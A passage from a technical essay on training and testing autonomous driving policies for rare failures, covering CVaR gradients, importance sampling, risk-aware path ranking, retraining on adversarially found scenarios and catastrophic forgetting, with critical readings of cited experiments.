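∂CVaR = (1/α) × [ ∫ ℓ ∂f dℓ − v f(v) ∂v ]

The unknown here is ∂v, the movement of the threshold. But the tail always holds exactly the fraction α of runs, so its total probability cannot change:

0 = ∫ ∂f dℓ − f(v) ∂v

This gives f(v) ∂v = ∫ ∂f dℓ. Putting that into the line before, and using ∂f = f × ∂log f, yields

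∂CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ (ℓ − v) ∂f dℓ = E[ (L − v) × ∂log f | L ≥ v ]

Nobody can write down the density of a loss that comes out of a simulator. Tamar and colleagues show that the same formula holds with the probability of the entire run in place of f. That probability is a product of the simulator's part, which does not depend on θ, and the policy's probabilities for its own actions, so only the latter remain in the derivative. The estimate from N runs is

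g = (1/(αN)) × Σᵢ (Lᵢ − v̂) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the first sum covers only runs with a loss of at least v̂, the loss of the αN-th worst run, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The update takes a step against g. Actions from the tail runs become less likely, in proportion to how far each run's loss exceeds the threshold.

It is tempting to skip the subtraction and apply an ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs. Tamar and colleagues give a simple case in which this fails. The payoff follows a bell curve with mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, and the objective is the average over the worse half. Raising θ by 1 raises that average by 1, so the correct gradient is always 1. Without the subtraction the estimate works out as about 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign whenever θ is above 1.25. (The paper prints a plus sign there, apparently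 by mistake, but its conclusion stands.)

The formula also discards almost all the runs. With 100,000 runs of policy A and α = 0.1%, only the worst 100 are kept. About 90 of these are scrapes whose loss equals the threshold, so they contribute nothing, and the entire gradient comes from about ten serious crashes. In a batch of 1,000 runs, the tail is a single run, which sets the threshold, so the gradient is exactly zero. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still treats this waste of data as the main obstacle twelve years later, and reports better sample efficiency from adding the gradient of the VaR to the objective.

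Discarding the good runs causes a second problem, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls blindness to success. Its example is a maze with a short path, where a guard sometimes demands a large payment, and a long path with no guard. The long path is best by CVaR over the worst 5%. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%, so the updates never used them. In most batches, the worst runs had also all timed out with the same score, which equalled the threshold, so the gradient was zero and learning stopped. A half-trained driving policy that crashes in 5% of runs, with a fixed penalty per crash, would get stuck in the same way at α = 0.1%.

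To fix this, the researchers start with α = 100%, which is ordinary training, and lower it to the target over the first 80% of the updates. This schedule alone taught the agent to take the short path, because early training ignored the risk. It worked once the researchers also oversampled episodes in which the guard was likely to be present and the penalty for meeting it was high. Training then exposed the agent to good strategies and evaluated them under bad conditions.

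A policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal for average reward but may not be for CVaR, because whether a small mishap puts a run into the worst 0.1% depends on what has already gone wrong in that run. Tamar and colleagues used such a policy anyway, and it behaved sensibly when they tested it on Tetris. The CVaR-trained player avoided building deep gaps, which score highly if the right piece arrives but are dangerous otherwise.

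### Letting a search supply the tail

Importance sampling, which makes rare failures cheap to count, can also make them cheap to learn from. Draw the scenarios from a proposal q instead of the base distribution p₀, and multiply each run's term by its weight w = p₀/q:

g = (1/(αN)) × Σᵢ wᵢ × (Lᵢ − v̂) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Estimating the threshold also requires the weights. Tamar and colleagues sort the runs from worst to best and add up their weights until the total reaches the share α of ordinary traffic. If a proposal produces policy A's serious crashes in 10% of runs instead of 0.01%, each crash has a weight of about 0.001, and 1,000 runs contain about 100 crashes, where plain sampling would need a million runs. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient by at least a factor of 1/α, or at least a thousandfold at α = 0.1%.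 Real proposals gain less. In Tetris, at α = 1%, importance sampling made training converge a little over twice as fast.

Greenberg and colleagues tested the combination in a driving game similar to the braking car example. The ego follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds and gets more reward the closer it stays. The leader picks a random action every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop each time, and the ego sees the leader's movements 0.7 seconds late. After every batch of 400 runs, the training program used the cross-entropy method to adjust the leader's probabilities so that the sampled runs stayed close to the worst 1% for the current policy. It also drew a fifth of each batch from the true probabilities, in case the policy developed a new weakness elsewhere.

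The resulting policy had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the alternatives. It kept more distance than an ordinarily trained policy, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary policy had. The plain CVaR gradient, without oversampling, did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR, the measure it was supposed to optimise. It learned from only the four worst runs of each batch.

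If a developer trains on the oversampled scenarios without the weights, the policy learns to drive as if hazards were as frequent as they are in the proposal. Suppose a pedestrian steps out between parked cars in 1 real run in 10,000, but in half of the runs drawn from the proposal. The policy can't see the pedestrian in advance, and slowing down beside parked cars would cut its crash rate in this hazard from 10% to 2%. If a crash counts as a loss of 100, the improvement justifies a loss from slower driving of at most 0.0008 per run at the real frequency. Without the weights, the policy would accept a loss of up to 4 per run.

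| Objective | Slowing down is worth at most |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, with weights | 0.0008 per run |
| CVaR over the worst 0.1%, with weights | 0.8 per run |
| Expected loss, without weights | 4 per run |

CVaR multiplies the importance of the hazard by 1/α, here 1,000, and the developer chooses α. Leaving out the weights multiplies it by however much the search happened to oversample the hazard, here 5,000. The next hazard might get a factor of 50 because the search found it later. The policy would then trade off the two hazards at a rate nobody chose.

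The weights matter less when the policy can recognise a hazard in time and respond to it without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The best response to a lead car that is already braking hard is the same whether that happens once a day or once a decade. Frequencies matter when the policy has to use the same behaviour in several situations, as with the parked cars. Dropping the weights from a CVaR objective can also make the gradient vanish. Under the proposal, 5% of runs end in a crash with a loss of 100, so the worst 0.1% of runs all have the same loss.

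Keeping the weights adds noise. A proposal that concentrates on pedestrians may draw some other hazard, such as debris on the road, 100 times less often than it really occurs. Each run with debris then has a weight of 100. The average over many batches is still right, but most batches contain no debris, and occasionally a single run changes the policy as much as 100 ordinary runs. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². A batch of 399 runs with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100 has an effective sample size of about 24, which means it is about as informative as 24 ordinary runs.

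Greenberg and colleagues clip every weight to between 1/5 and 5. The upper limit removes the spikes but underweights whatever the proposal samples too rarely. The lower limit is a bigger problem for very rare hazards. The pedestrian's correct weight is 0.0002, and clipping raises it to 0.2, so the hazard counts 1,000 times more than it should. Defensive importance sampling is a cleaner alternative. If a fifth of each batch comes from the base distribution, no weight can exceed 5 and the small weights stay correct.

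### Driving policies that learned from a predicted tail

Other researchers avoided the waste by having the policy learn from the predictions of a critic, a network that predicts future reward from a given state and action. If the critic predicts a whole distribution instead of an average, the program can compute CVaR from the prediction and use every step of every run to train the policy. The CVaR estimate is then only as accurate as the critic's prediction of the tail.

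*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), an early driving example from Apple, trained a policy to control a car's acceleration during a left turn across traffic and during a highway merge. Other drivers randomly yielded to the car, ignored it or sped up. The policy received α as an input, so one network could drive at any level of caution. The tests used faster or denser traffic than the training, with 100 runs per setting. The results were better for the left turn than for the merge. On the left turn, the policy had no collisions and completed every run for α of 0.3 or less, while a policy trained with PPO collided in 15% to 49% of runs.

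| Policy in the altered merge tests | Collisions | Completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| Ordinary training (DDPG) | 1–5% | 95–99% |

At α = 0.02 the car is safe because it hardly ever merges. At α = 1 the policy should be as indifferent to risk as the one from DDPG, the standard algorithm the researchers built on, but the last two rows show that it crashes several times as often. Some of the apparent benefit of a low α may therefore come from the shared network driving badly at α = 1.

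The meaning of α in these results is also uncertain. Tang and colleagues assume that future reward follows a bell curve, for which CVaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The formula in their paper evaluates the bell curve at α, but it should use the curve's α-quantile. If the experiments used the formula as printed, α = 0.02 corresponded to roughly the worst half of outcomes, not the worst 2%.

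A bell curve fits crash losses poorly because nearly all runs end well and a few end terribly. Policy A's losses have a standard deviation of about 1.0. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of 3.4 over the worst 0.1% of runs, less than a third of the true 10.9.

In RACER, Stachowicz and Levine replaced the bell curve with a histogram and trained several critics side by side. The critics' predictions are similar where there is plenty of data and differ in unfamiliar situations. Pooling the predictions widens the tail in those situations, so a policy trained on CVaR also avoids them. Before one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the danger, which barely changed the average prediction but sharply lowered the CVaR. RACER also capped the car's speed at first and raised the cap as the critics' predictions became less uncertain.

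On a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, RACER failed twice during training, compared with four times for a standard algorithm, and reached 3.32 m/s instead of 2.92. Those failure counts are too small to mean much, but the simulations are more convincing. Over 250,000 steps, rollovers fell from 287 to 69 on flat ground and from 363 to 100 on bumpy ground, and the final policies were faster in both cases. Without the speed cap there were 108 and 152 rollovers, so most of the improvement did not depend on it. However, all these failures happened during learning, which matters when training takes place on real hardware. Crashes in simulation damage nothing, so there only the finished policy's failures matter. Stachowicz and Levine state that they do not offer the kind of safety constraint that a full-scale autonomous car would need.

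### Ranking paths by CVaR

CVaR can also enter after training, when the vehicle chooses between paths. Many recent planners propose a set of candidate paths, score each and drive the best. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, took such a planner, called DrivoR, left its path generator alone and replaced the scoring. For each of 64 candidates, their evaluator predicts how the path would turn out in four possible futures, and summarises the outcomes as ten quantiles running from bad to good. With α = 20%, CVaR is the average of the two lowest. With the paper's settings the score works out as

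score = ½ × mean + ½ × CVaR − 0.1 × spread across the four futures

Suppose one path has eight quantiles at 0.95 and two at 0.50, and another has all ten at 0.84. The first has the higher mean, 0.86. But if the score weights the mean and CVaR equally, the first path scores 0.68 and the second 0.84, so the vehicle takes the second.

On the NAVSIM benchmark, the PDM Score rose from 93.1 to 94.2. The share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 98.9% to 99.5%, while progress fell from 89.1 to 88.7. On a harder set of scenes, the extended score rose from 48.3 to 51.3. Most of the improvement in the PDM and extended scores came from predicting the futures, not from risk aversion. When the researchers added the components one at a time, the last step, ranking by CVaR and spread instead of the mean, raised the PDM Score from 93.9 to 94.2 and the extended score from 50.6 to 51.3. These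 are single values without error bars. In closed-loop simulation, the full system raised a combined driving score from 35.7 to 39.5.

Ranking can only choose among the paths the policy proposes, so it cannot prevent a collision if all 64 hit the pedestrian. Training on CVaR changes which paths the policy proposes, but it can also degrade driving skills the policy has already learned. Changing the ranking rule does not carry that risk because it leaves the policy unchanged.

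The tails also differ: in training, the worst 0.1% refers to all traffic, so a quiet road contributes nothing, whereas Zhao and colleagues take the worst fifth of the predicted outcomes within each scene, quiet roads included. They also weight their four futures equally, whether or not they are equally probable, and a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 drives will seldom be one of them. Tang and colleagues note that a critic's prediction assumes a particular policy for the rest of the drive, so one cautious action achieves little if later choices undo it. Scoring paths several seconds long reduces this problem, but in closed-loop driving the planner chooses again before the path ends.

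### Overcaution, alpha and severity

The merge results show the most practical objection to training on the tail, which is that a policy can avoid crashes by not moving. In the scoring that Tang and colleagues used, a collision scores −50, a completed merge scores between 10 and 60, and an abandoned attempt scores 0. Suppose that a completed merge scores 20 and that one attempt in 100 ends in a collision. The average score is 19.3, but the worst 2% of attempts average −15, so giving up has the better CVaR at that level. Unavoidable crashes make this worse because they fill the tail whatever the policy does.

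One way to reduce overcaution is to penalise waiting in the loss. If an abandoned merge carried a 20-point penalty, merging would again be the better choice. Another way is to keep the average in the objective. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, optimise the mean and CVaR together, while *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) seeks the best average performance among policies whose CVaR stays below a set value. A limit of 5 would exclude policy A and allow policy B, and B would get no reward for driving even more slowly. Some overcaution also comes from poor optimisation. In the driving game of Greenberg and colleagues, the plain CVaR gradient produced a policy that stayed much further back than it needed to, and the policy with the better CVaR followed more closely.

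If a serious crash counted 300 instead of 100, B would have the lower expected loss, so choosing it would not require CVaR. But raising the collision penalty is not obviously better. When Tang and colleagues tried a penalty of 1,000 instead of 50, the policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

A second complaint is that α is arbitrary, since nothing in traffic singles out the worst 0.1% over the worst 1%. The choice can matter a great deal, as the merge results show, and Stachowicz and Levine found that performance dropped steeply once they narrowed the tail to the worst 5% or less. But the average is no less arbitrary, because it is CVaR with α = 100%. Developers can also check how much their conclusion depends on α. B beats A for every α from just above 0.002% up to about 40%, so they can prefer B without defending 0.1% in particular. If the ranking of two policies changes between 0.1%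 and 0.2%, the comparison is too close to settle with CVaR.

The severity scale is harder to defend, because it is unclear why a serious crash should count as 100 times as bad as a scrape. A policy that has a moderate collision, with a loss of 2, in 0.1% of runs and no serious crashes has a CVaR of 2, which is better than B's 2.98. If a serious crash counted as 40 instead of 100, B's CVaR would be 1.78 and B would rank as safer. Failure probability has the same problem, because it also uses a severity scale. It scores every outcome below a threshold as 0 and every outcome above it as 1, so a scrape and a fatal crash count the same. I would prefer a debatable scale that is written down to that default, but a developer who uses CVaR should at least rescore the stored runs under several scales before claiming that one policy is safer.

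## Retraining on the scenarios a search has found

The simplest way to use the dangerous scenarios a search has found is to train the policy on them more often, without changing the reward. Whether this lowers the failure probability, as the second premise requires, depends on which scenarios the developer adds and how much ordinary driving remains in the training mix.

### A library of failures

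Dagdanov and colleagues tried this with their adaptive cruise control. In each 25-second run, the ego car starts at 10 to 40 m/s, 10 to 120 m behind a lead car. The lead car has its own starting speed and follows the Intelligent Driver Model as it moves towards a target speed.

Training begins with 300,000 steps on scenarios drawn evenly from these ranges, which produces Generation 0. A search program then runs 8,192 scenarios against that policy and stores them in a library. Training resumes from the same parameters for another 300,000 steps. Half of these runs use scenarios drawn evenly as before, and half use scenarios from the library. The cycle continues up to Generation 3, so each policy trains for 1.2 million steps in total.

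The library favours recent searches, because a policy learns little from failures it has already overcome. After n searches, the scenarios from search k supply this share of the training runs:

share = ½ × k / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In the last retraining, the first search supplies 1/12 of the runs, the second 1/6 and the third 1/4.

The researchers compared five search methods. Three focus on dangerous scenarios: the cross-entropy method, adaptive multilevel splitting and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and then simulates the scenario with the largest expected improvement. The other two are random sampling and grid search, which steps through evenly spaced values. The library keeps all 8,192 scenarios, including the harmless ones. Retraining a policy on grid search results therefore uses almost the same mixture of scenarios as before, which makes it a rough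 control for the effect of extra training.

For the final test, the researchers ran the three danger-seeking methods against all Generation 3 policies and picked 1,000 scenarios with a time-to-collision below 5 seconds.

| Search that filled the library | Collisions in 1,000 risky scenarios |
|---|---|
| Grid search | 328 ± 21 |
| Random sampling | 182 ± 15 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 ± 17 |
| Cross-entropy method | 105 ± 25 |
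| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 ± 12 |

Every policy was trained with the same reward and number of steps, so the comparison tests the effect of the library's contents. Splitting may have produced the best policy because it found several clusters of dangerous scenarios, while the cross-entropy method converged on one. But Bayesian optimisation also found several, and its policy did worse than the cross-entropy method's. The error bars come from repeating the test five times, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Grid search and random sampling both fill the library with mostly ordinary scenarios, yet their policies differ by 146 collisions, so chance in training may account for much of the variation in the table.

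The test also favours the three best policies, since its scenarios came from the same kinds of search that had supplied their training. The researchers avoided this problem in a second test by running every generation on evenly drawn scenarios, and found fewer collisions after each round of retraining. Unlike a base distribution, however, an even draw gives a start at 40 m/s just behind a slow car the same weight as an everyday situation, so the result doesn't show how the failure probability in ordinary traffic changed.

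The Intelligent Driver Model drove the ego vehicle through all 1,000 risky scenarios without crashing, even with its braking capped at 4 m/s², so a crash was avoidable in every scenario. The best retrained policy still crashed in 27 of them.

### Practising against a trained adversary

A developer can also put the adversary into the training runs. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a simulated two-lane highway with two cars. The ego earns points for speed and keeping right, and loses them for a collision. The adversary drives the car in front. It starts as a copy of the ego's policy and earns points for driving well, letting the ego close in and causing a collision. The points for good driving are meant to discourage crashes that the ego could not avoid. A run ends when the ego overtakes, so the adversary can't learn to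 ram it from behind.

Before retraining, the ego hardly ever crashed behind a rule-based car, but it crashed in 39% of runs behind a car that chose its actions at random and in 95% behind the adversary. The researchers then retrained the ego ten times, each for 2,000 runs, against the most effective of their ten adversaries. None of the ten retrained policies crashed in tests with that adversary.

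The ego achieved this by slowing to 20 m/s and holding that speed. The simulator normally allows neither car to drive any slower, so the ego never catches up with the car ahead. It also never overtook, and every run lasted the full 30 seconds. On a real road the car in front can brake to a standstill, so this solution depends on a limit of the simulator. This dependence could not show up in the test, which used the same frozen adversary as the retraining. Tests against the other nine adversaries would have shown whether the ego had learned anything more general, although the minimum speed would have protected it there too. Doreste and colleagues ask whether behaviour like the adversary's is likely enough on real roads to justify driving so slowly, and suggest a smaller collision penalty.

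*ScenePilot* (2026), which fine-tunes a policy on adversarial scenarios for 500 rounds, also warns that training for too long can produce a policy that just stops the car. To avoid this, it evaluates saved versions of the policy every 50 rounds and reports the best one.

### Aiming at the current policy

A fixed adversary or a fixed set of scenarios loses its value as the policy improves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT* (short for closed-loop adversarial training), generate a new scenario for every training run. They start from a recorded traffic scene, choose one car as the opponent and keep the first second of the recording. A motion-prediction network then proposes 32 paths that the opponent might plausibly take over the next eight seconds. CAT compares each path with the ego's last five runs in the same scene and scores it:

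score = probability of the path × share of recent ego runs that it would hit

The share gives more weight to ego runs that are more probable under the current policy and slightly less to late collisions, because predictions become less certain with time. Suppose one path has a probability of 10% and would have hit the ego in one of five equally probable runs, while another has a probability of 3% and would have hit it in all five. Without the discount for late collisions, the paths score 0.02 and 0.03, so the opponent takes the second. The score favours plausible attacks, as adaptive stress testing does, but needs no new simulation. Generating a scenario takes about 3 seconds, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier generator with a similar success rate.

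The researchers trained policies from scratch on 400 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them on 100 others.

| Traffic in training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Route completed in recorded traffic | Crashes in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Adversarial, from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Adversarial, generated once | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
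| Adversarial, regenerated for each run (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

The last two rows isolate the benefit of targeting the current policy. In the third row, the opponent's path is dangerous to the ego vehicle on its recorded path. In the fourth, it is dangerous to the policy on its own recent runs. Training on the hand-written attacks led to the familiar problem of overcaution, with fewer crashes but less distance covered.

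CAT also generated the adversarial test traffic, separately for each policy, so the last column partly measures how well a policy handles the generator it trained against. The recorded traffic is a better test because no search produced it, but other teams have found a smaller benefit there. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator and learning algorithm and measured a collision rate of 18.2% after training on recorded traffic and 16.2% after CAT. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports 18% for CAT, with an error of 5 points.

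A crash rate of 13.4% still means a crash in about one of every seven nine-second scenes. Some of these crashes happen because the recorded cars don't react. The Intelligent Driver Model, which doesn't drive recklessly, crashed in 34% of unaltered scenes. But these policies are also far weaker than one that fails once in 100,000 runs, so a method that lowers the crash rate from 20% to 13% may not help a policy whose remaining failures are rare and unlike one another.

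How the developer selects scenarios can matter as much as how the generator makes them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) used only adversarial scenarios that the policy could in principle survive. Choosing among them according to what the policy could currently learn led to a crash rate of 11.8% in normal traffic, compared with 14.7% for a fixed sampling scheme.

### Updated, frozen and uniform quotas

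Updating the scenarios takes time because the developer has to test the policy again after every round. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much the updates add. They used large pre-trained driving models, most of which combine a language model that interprets camera images with a component that plans the path. The main hazard was a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The team inserted both into 3D reconstructions of real streets, whereas World Engine, a related system, searches existing recordings for failure-prone scenes. The models learned by imitating a rule-based expert in the reconstructed scenes, so there was no reward to change.

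The difficulty of a scenario depends on the time-to-collision d, in seconds, when the pedestrian first becomes visible. Suppose the ego drives at 4 m/s, reacts after half a second and stops 1 m short of the pedestrian. It then has 4d − 3 metres in which to brake, so it has to decelerate at

4² / (2 × (4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3) m/s²

This comes to 5.7 m/s² for d = 1.1 and 1.6 m/s² for d = 2. The researchers divided the range into four difficulty levels. After each round, they measured the share of scenarios at each level in which the model planned a collision. These shares form the failure map. They then divided the next round's 400 new scenarios among the levels in proportion to these shares, with a minimum weight of 0.05 per level. If the model fails in 90%, 60%, 30% and 2% of scenarios at the four levels, the levels receive about 195, 130, 65 and 10 scenarios.

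To isolate the effect of the map, the team continued training the same first-round model in four ways, each with the same number of steps. One updated the map after every round, one kept the first map, one gave every level the same quota, and one drew scenarios at random. The table shows the share of planned paths that avoided the pedestrian around the moment the pedestrian emerged.

| Choice of new scenarios | 40,000 steps | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
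|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated map | 66.7% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| Frozen map | 66.7% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Uniform quotas | 66.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Random sampling | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Using a failure map seems to help, but only the last column gives any evidence for updating it. The percentages come from 1,089 planned paths in 200 test scenarios, and each has a standard error of about 1.3 to 3 points, depending on how similar the paths within a scenario are. The 6-point lead over uniform quotas is therefore reasonable evidence that using a map helps, but the 2.8-point difference between the updated and frozen maps could easily be chance.

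The test scenarios came from 20 streets that the researchers had not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. However, these scenarios had the same template and the same four difficulty levels as the training scenarios. The experiment therefore shows that the improvement carries over to new streets, but it does not test whether the improvement carries over to kinds of hazard that the researchers had not anticipated.

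For every scenario with a pedestrian, the training data also included a copy with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left these copies out, the model braked indiscriminately, and its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 67% to 22% of the expert's. A team that tracked only collisions would have chosen this worse model, because its share of collision-free paths was 94%, up from 75%.

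The results also depend on whether the model drives or only plans. Five open-loop rounds of training raised the share of collision-free paths from 26% to 58% for one model, AutoVLA. But when it then drove in closed-loop simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before any retraining. Two further closed-loop rounds, in which the expert corrected the model in situations it had reached itself, reduced this to 12%. Another model, ReCogDrive, improved in both kinds of test. On a test track with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials before retraining, four after the open-loop rounds and two after the closed-loop rounds, but five trials are too few to rank the versions.

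### Searching for the best training mixture

The failure map assumes that a policy learns most from the scenarios in which it fails most often. That may be wrong, since some failures may be too hard to learn from and some easy scenarios may teach skills that help elsewhere. Ye and colleagues make no such assumption. They treat the distribution of training scenarios, q, as a variable to optimise, and measure its value by the result of training on it:

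V(q; θ) = F( U(θ, q) )

Here θ is the policy's current parameters, U(θ, q) is the parameters after a fixed amount of training on q, and F is the resulting policy's score in a separate set of scenes. Each evaluation of V requires a training run, and there is no gradient to follow, so the researchers used an evolutionary search. Each of the 12 generations has ten candidate distributions, whose settings include traffic density, speeds and following distances. A policy trains on each candidate for 25,000 steps, and the search recombines and mutates the settings of the best candidates. The next generation also inherits their trained policies, which explains the reference to Lamarck, who believed that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired.

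The whole search takes 3 million training steps. To make the result reusable, the researchers averaged the best distributions into a fixed schedule of six stages, which takes 300,000 steps. The schedule starts with dense traffic rather than going from easy to hard. Calm traffic comes next, then fast and dense traffic, then roads with complicated edges. Unlike the scenarios in a library of near-crashes, the last two stages have slow, well-spaced traffic.

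| Training scenarios | Overall score | Collisions, Waymo | Collisions, nuScenes | Left the road, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 78.6 ± 1.6 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy to hard | 79.8 ± 1.4 | 15.2% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| CAT | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 16.2% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Six-stage schedule | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 13.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

This comparison is more trustworthy than most because neither the training nor the evolutionary search had used the test recordings, and each row averages five separately trained policies. It is less clear that the schedule makes driving safer. The score weights a percentage point of completed runs 2.4 times as heavily as a percentage point of collisions, and it ignores how severe the collisions are. On nuScenes, a second dataset of recordings, the schedule led to slightly more collisions than CAT, and most of its gain there came from staying on the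 road. The equal budget of 300,000 steps also excludes the 3 million steps used to find the schedule.

The researchers tried to isolate the value of the search by replacing it with scenarios chosen at random at every stage. The score fell to 71.8, well below the score for ordinary recorded traffic, so either random mixtures are harmful or this single run went badly. The ablations do not include training on the same six sets of scenarios in a different order, which would have shown whether the order matters.

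### Forgetting and the mixing ratio

A policy uses one set of parameters for all its driving, so an update that improves how it handles one situation also changes its behaviour in others. If the training data contain only failures, the objective does not penalise the policy for getting worse at ordinary driving. Researchers call the resulting loss of skills catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is to mix ordinary driving data back in.

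Luo and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the share of ordinary driving data over four rounds of retraining. To track forgetting, they used the model's error in predicting human paths in ordinary scenes.

| Share of ordinary data | Collision-free paths | Increase in ordinary driving error |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 39.0% | – |
| 0% | 79.6% | 41.3% |
| 50% | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| 67% | 74.4% | 4.6% |
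| 80% | 75.1% | 5.4% |

Using ordinary driving for half the training data removed about nine tenths of the forgetting and lowered performance in the pedestrian scenarios by about 3 points. Raising the share above half brought no further benefit. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), on adversarial training outside driving, also found large improvements from including a moderate share of the original data. However, the measure of forgetting has the same weakness as the imitation loss, because a model could keep a low error and still become more likely to crash in ordinary traffic.

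With CAT, crashes in recorded traffic fell even though every training run in its published algorithm is adversarial. But those policies trained from scratch, so they had no earlier skills to lose, and only one car per scene attacks, so the runs still contain a good deal of ordinary driving. The right mixing ratio therefore depends on what the policy could already do and on how far the added scenarios differ from normal traffic. The half-and-half split that Dagdanov and colleagues used is a reasonable starting point, but they did not test alternatives.

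Without importance weights, the ratio of ordinary to hazardous data also affects how cautiously the policy drives. Raising the share of ordinary data to protect old skills makes hazards rarer in training and the policy less cautious. Paired scenes, with and without the pedestrian, reduce this conflict when the policy can tell the two scenes apart.

New skills can also interfere with one another. Luo and colleagues took the models that had practised with pedestrians and trained them to stop at stop signs, using pedestrian scenes for half of the generated data. Both models kept most of the earlier skill. ReCogDrive's share of collision-free paths fell from 76.5% to 66.9% during training, then recovered to 73.3%. But the models learned the new skill more slowly. AutoVLA stopped correctly in 60% of cases, compared with 90% when it learned stop signs without the pedestrian training first. The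 size of that gap is uncertain because the stopping test covers only ten separate approaches to an intersection.

### Cycling between failures

Retraining can also bring back a failure that an earlier round fixed. Suppose a search finds that the ego brakes too late for the car ahead. After retraining, it brakes early and hard, and the next search finds that cars behind now run into it. Training on those failures makes the braking gentler, and the ego again brakes too late for the car ahead. Each round lowers the failure rate on the scenarios from the latest search, yet the policy may be no safer than at the start.

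A library reduces this risk if it keeps old failures and gives them enough weight. Under Dagdanov and colleagues' formula, the first search supplies 8% of the training runs after three searches but less than 1% after ten. Their experiment stopped after three rounds of retraining, too early for this decline to matter.

Training against a learning adversary carries the same risk, since each side keeps adapting to the other. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) notes that such contests are often unstable and that the adversary may settle on a single unrealistic attack. Its method therefore draws candidate paths from a traffic model and chooses among them at random, with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the ego's expected reward and τ is a temperature setting. If the ego's expected reward is 10 points against one candidate and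 12 against another, a temperature of 1 gives the harsher attack a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 4 lowers it to 62%. The ego therefore keeps practising against a variety of attacks. The method also retrains the traffic model as the ego improves, so that the model continues to generate attacks that work.

Developers can also reject a round of retraining that makes the policy worse. Luo and colleagues keep a new version only if it does better on a fixed development set. When they accepted every version instead, the fourth round lowered the share of collision-free paths from 75.1% to 70.1%. This check protects only against failures that the development set covers, so the set needs scenarios from every earlier search to detect the return of an old weakness. The final safety test needs a different set, because the development set has already been used to choose which versions to keep.

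## Learning the right action from a failed run

After a policy crashes in a scenario found by search, it still has to learn what it should have done. The pedestrian models in the previous section could copy a rule-based expert, but in most post-training the policy receives only a score. Human experts could supply the correct actions, but *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that labelling the situations a policy gets into is often too expensive at scale.

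In the braking car example with a starting gap of 25 m, the ego hits the lead car after about 3.3 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the run has 33 actions, 10 to hold speed and 23 to brake. The decision at 0.8 seconds is the last one at which braking could prevent the collision. The 24 actions after it affect only the speed of the impact. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each action contributed to the result.

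The simplest policy gradient weights every action in a failed run by the same bad result, so all 33 actions become less likely, including the 23 braking actions that were right. These errors average out over many runs, because runs with early braking end better, but only if the policy sometimes brakes early. A critic can help locate the mistake, since its prediction of future reward should fall as the ego misses its last chance to brake in time. Neither the run's score nor the critic's prediction can supply the right action if the policy never tries it.

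### Comparing paths with one another

Many recent driving models learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a critic. The method comes from DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning in language models. The policy samples several answers to the same problem, and the update makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage. *OR Else* (2026) gives the formula as

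advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / max(standard deviation of the group, δ)

where rᵢ is the reward and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In driving, an answer is usually a planned path, and the reward can be its PDM Score, as in *FocusDrive* (2026). Suppose the policy samples four plans for the braking car at a gap of 25 m, with the same assumptions about progress and comfort as before.

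| Braking starts after | Outcome | PDMS | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | stops in time | 0.79 | +1.53 |
| 0.8 s | near miss | 0.38 | +0.26 |
| 1.0 s | collision at 6 m/s | 0 | −0.89 |
| 1.2 s | collision at 9 m/s | 0 | −0.89 |

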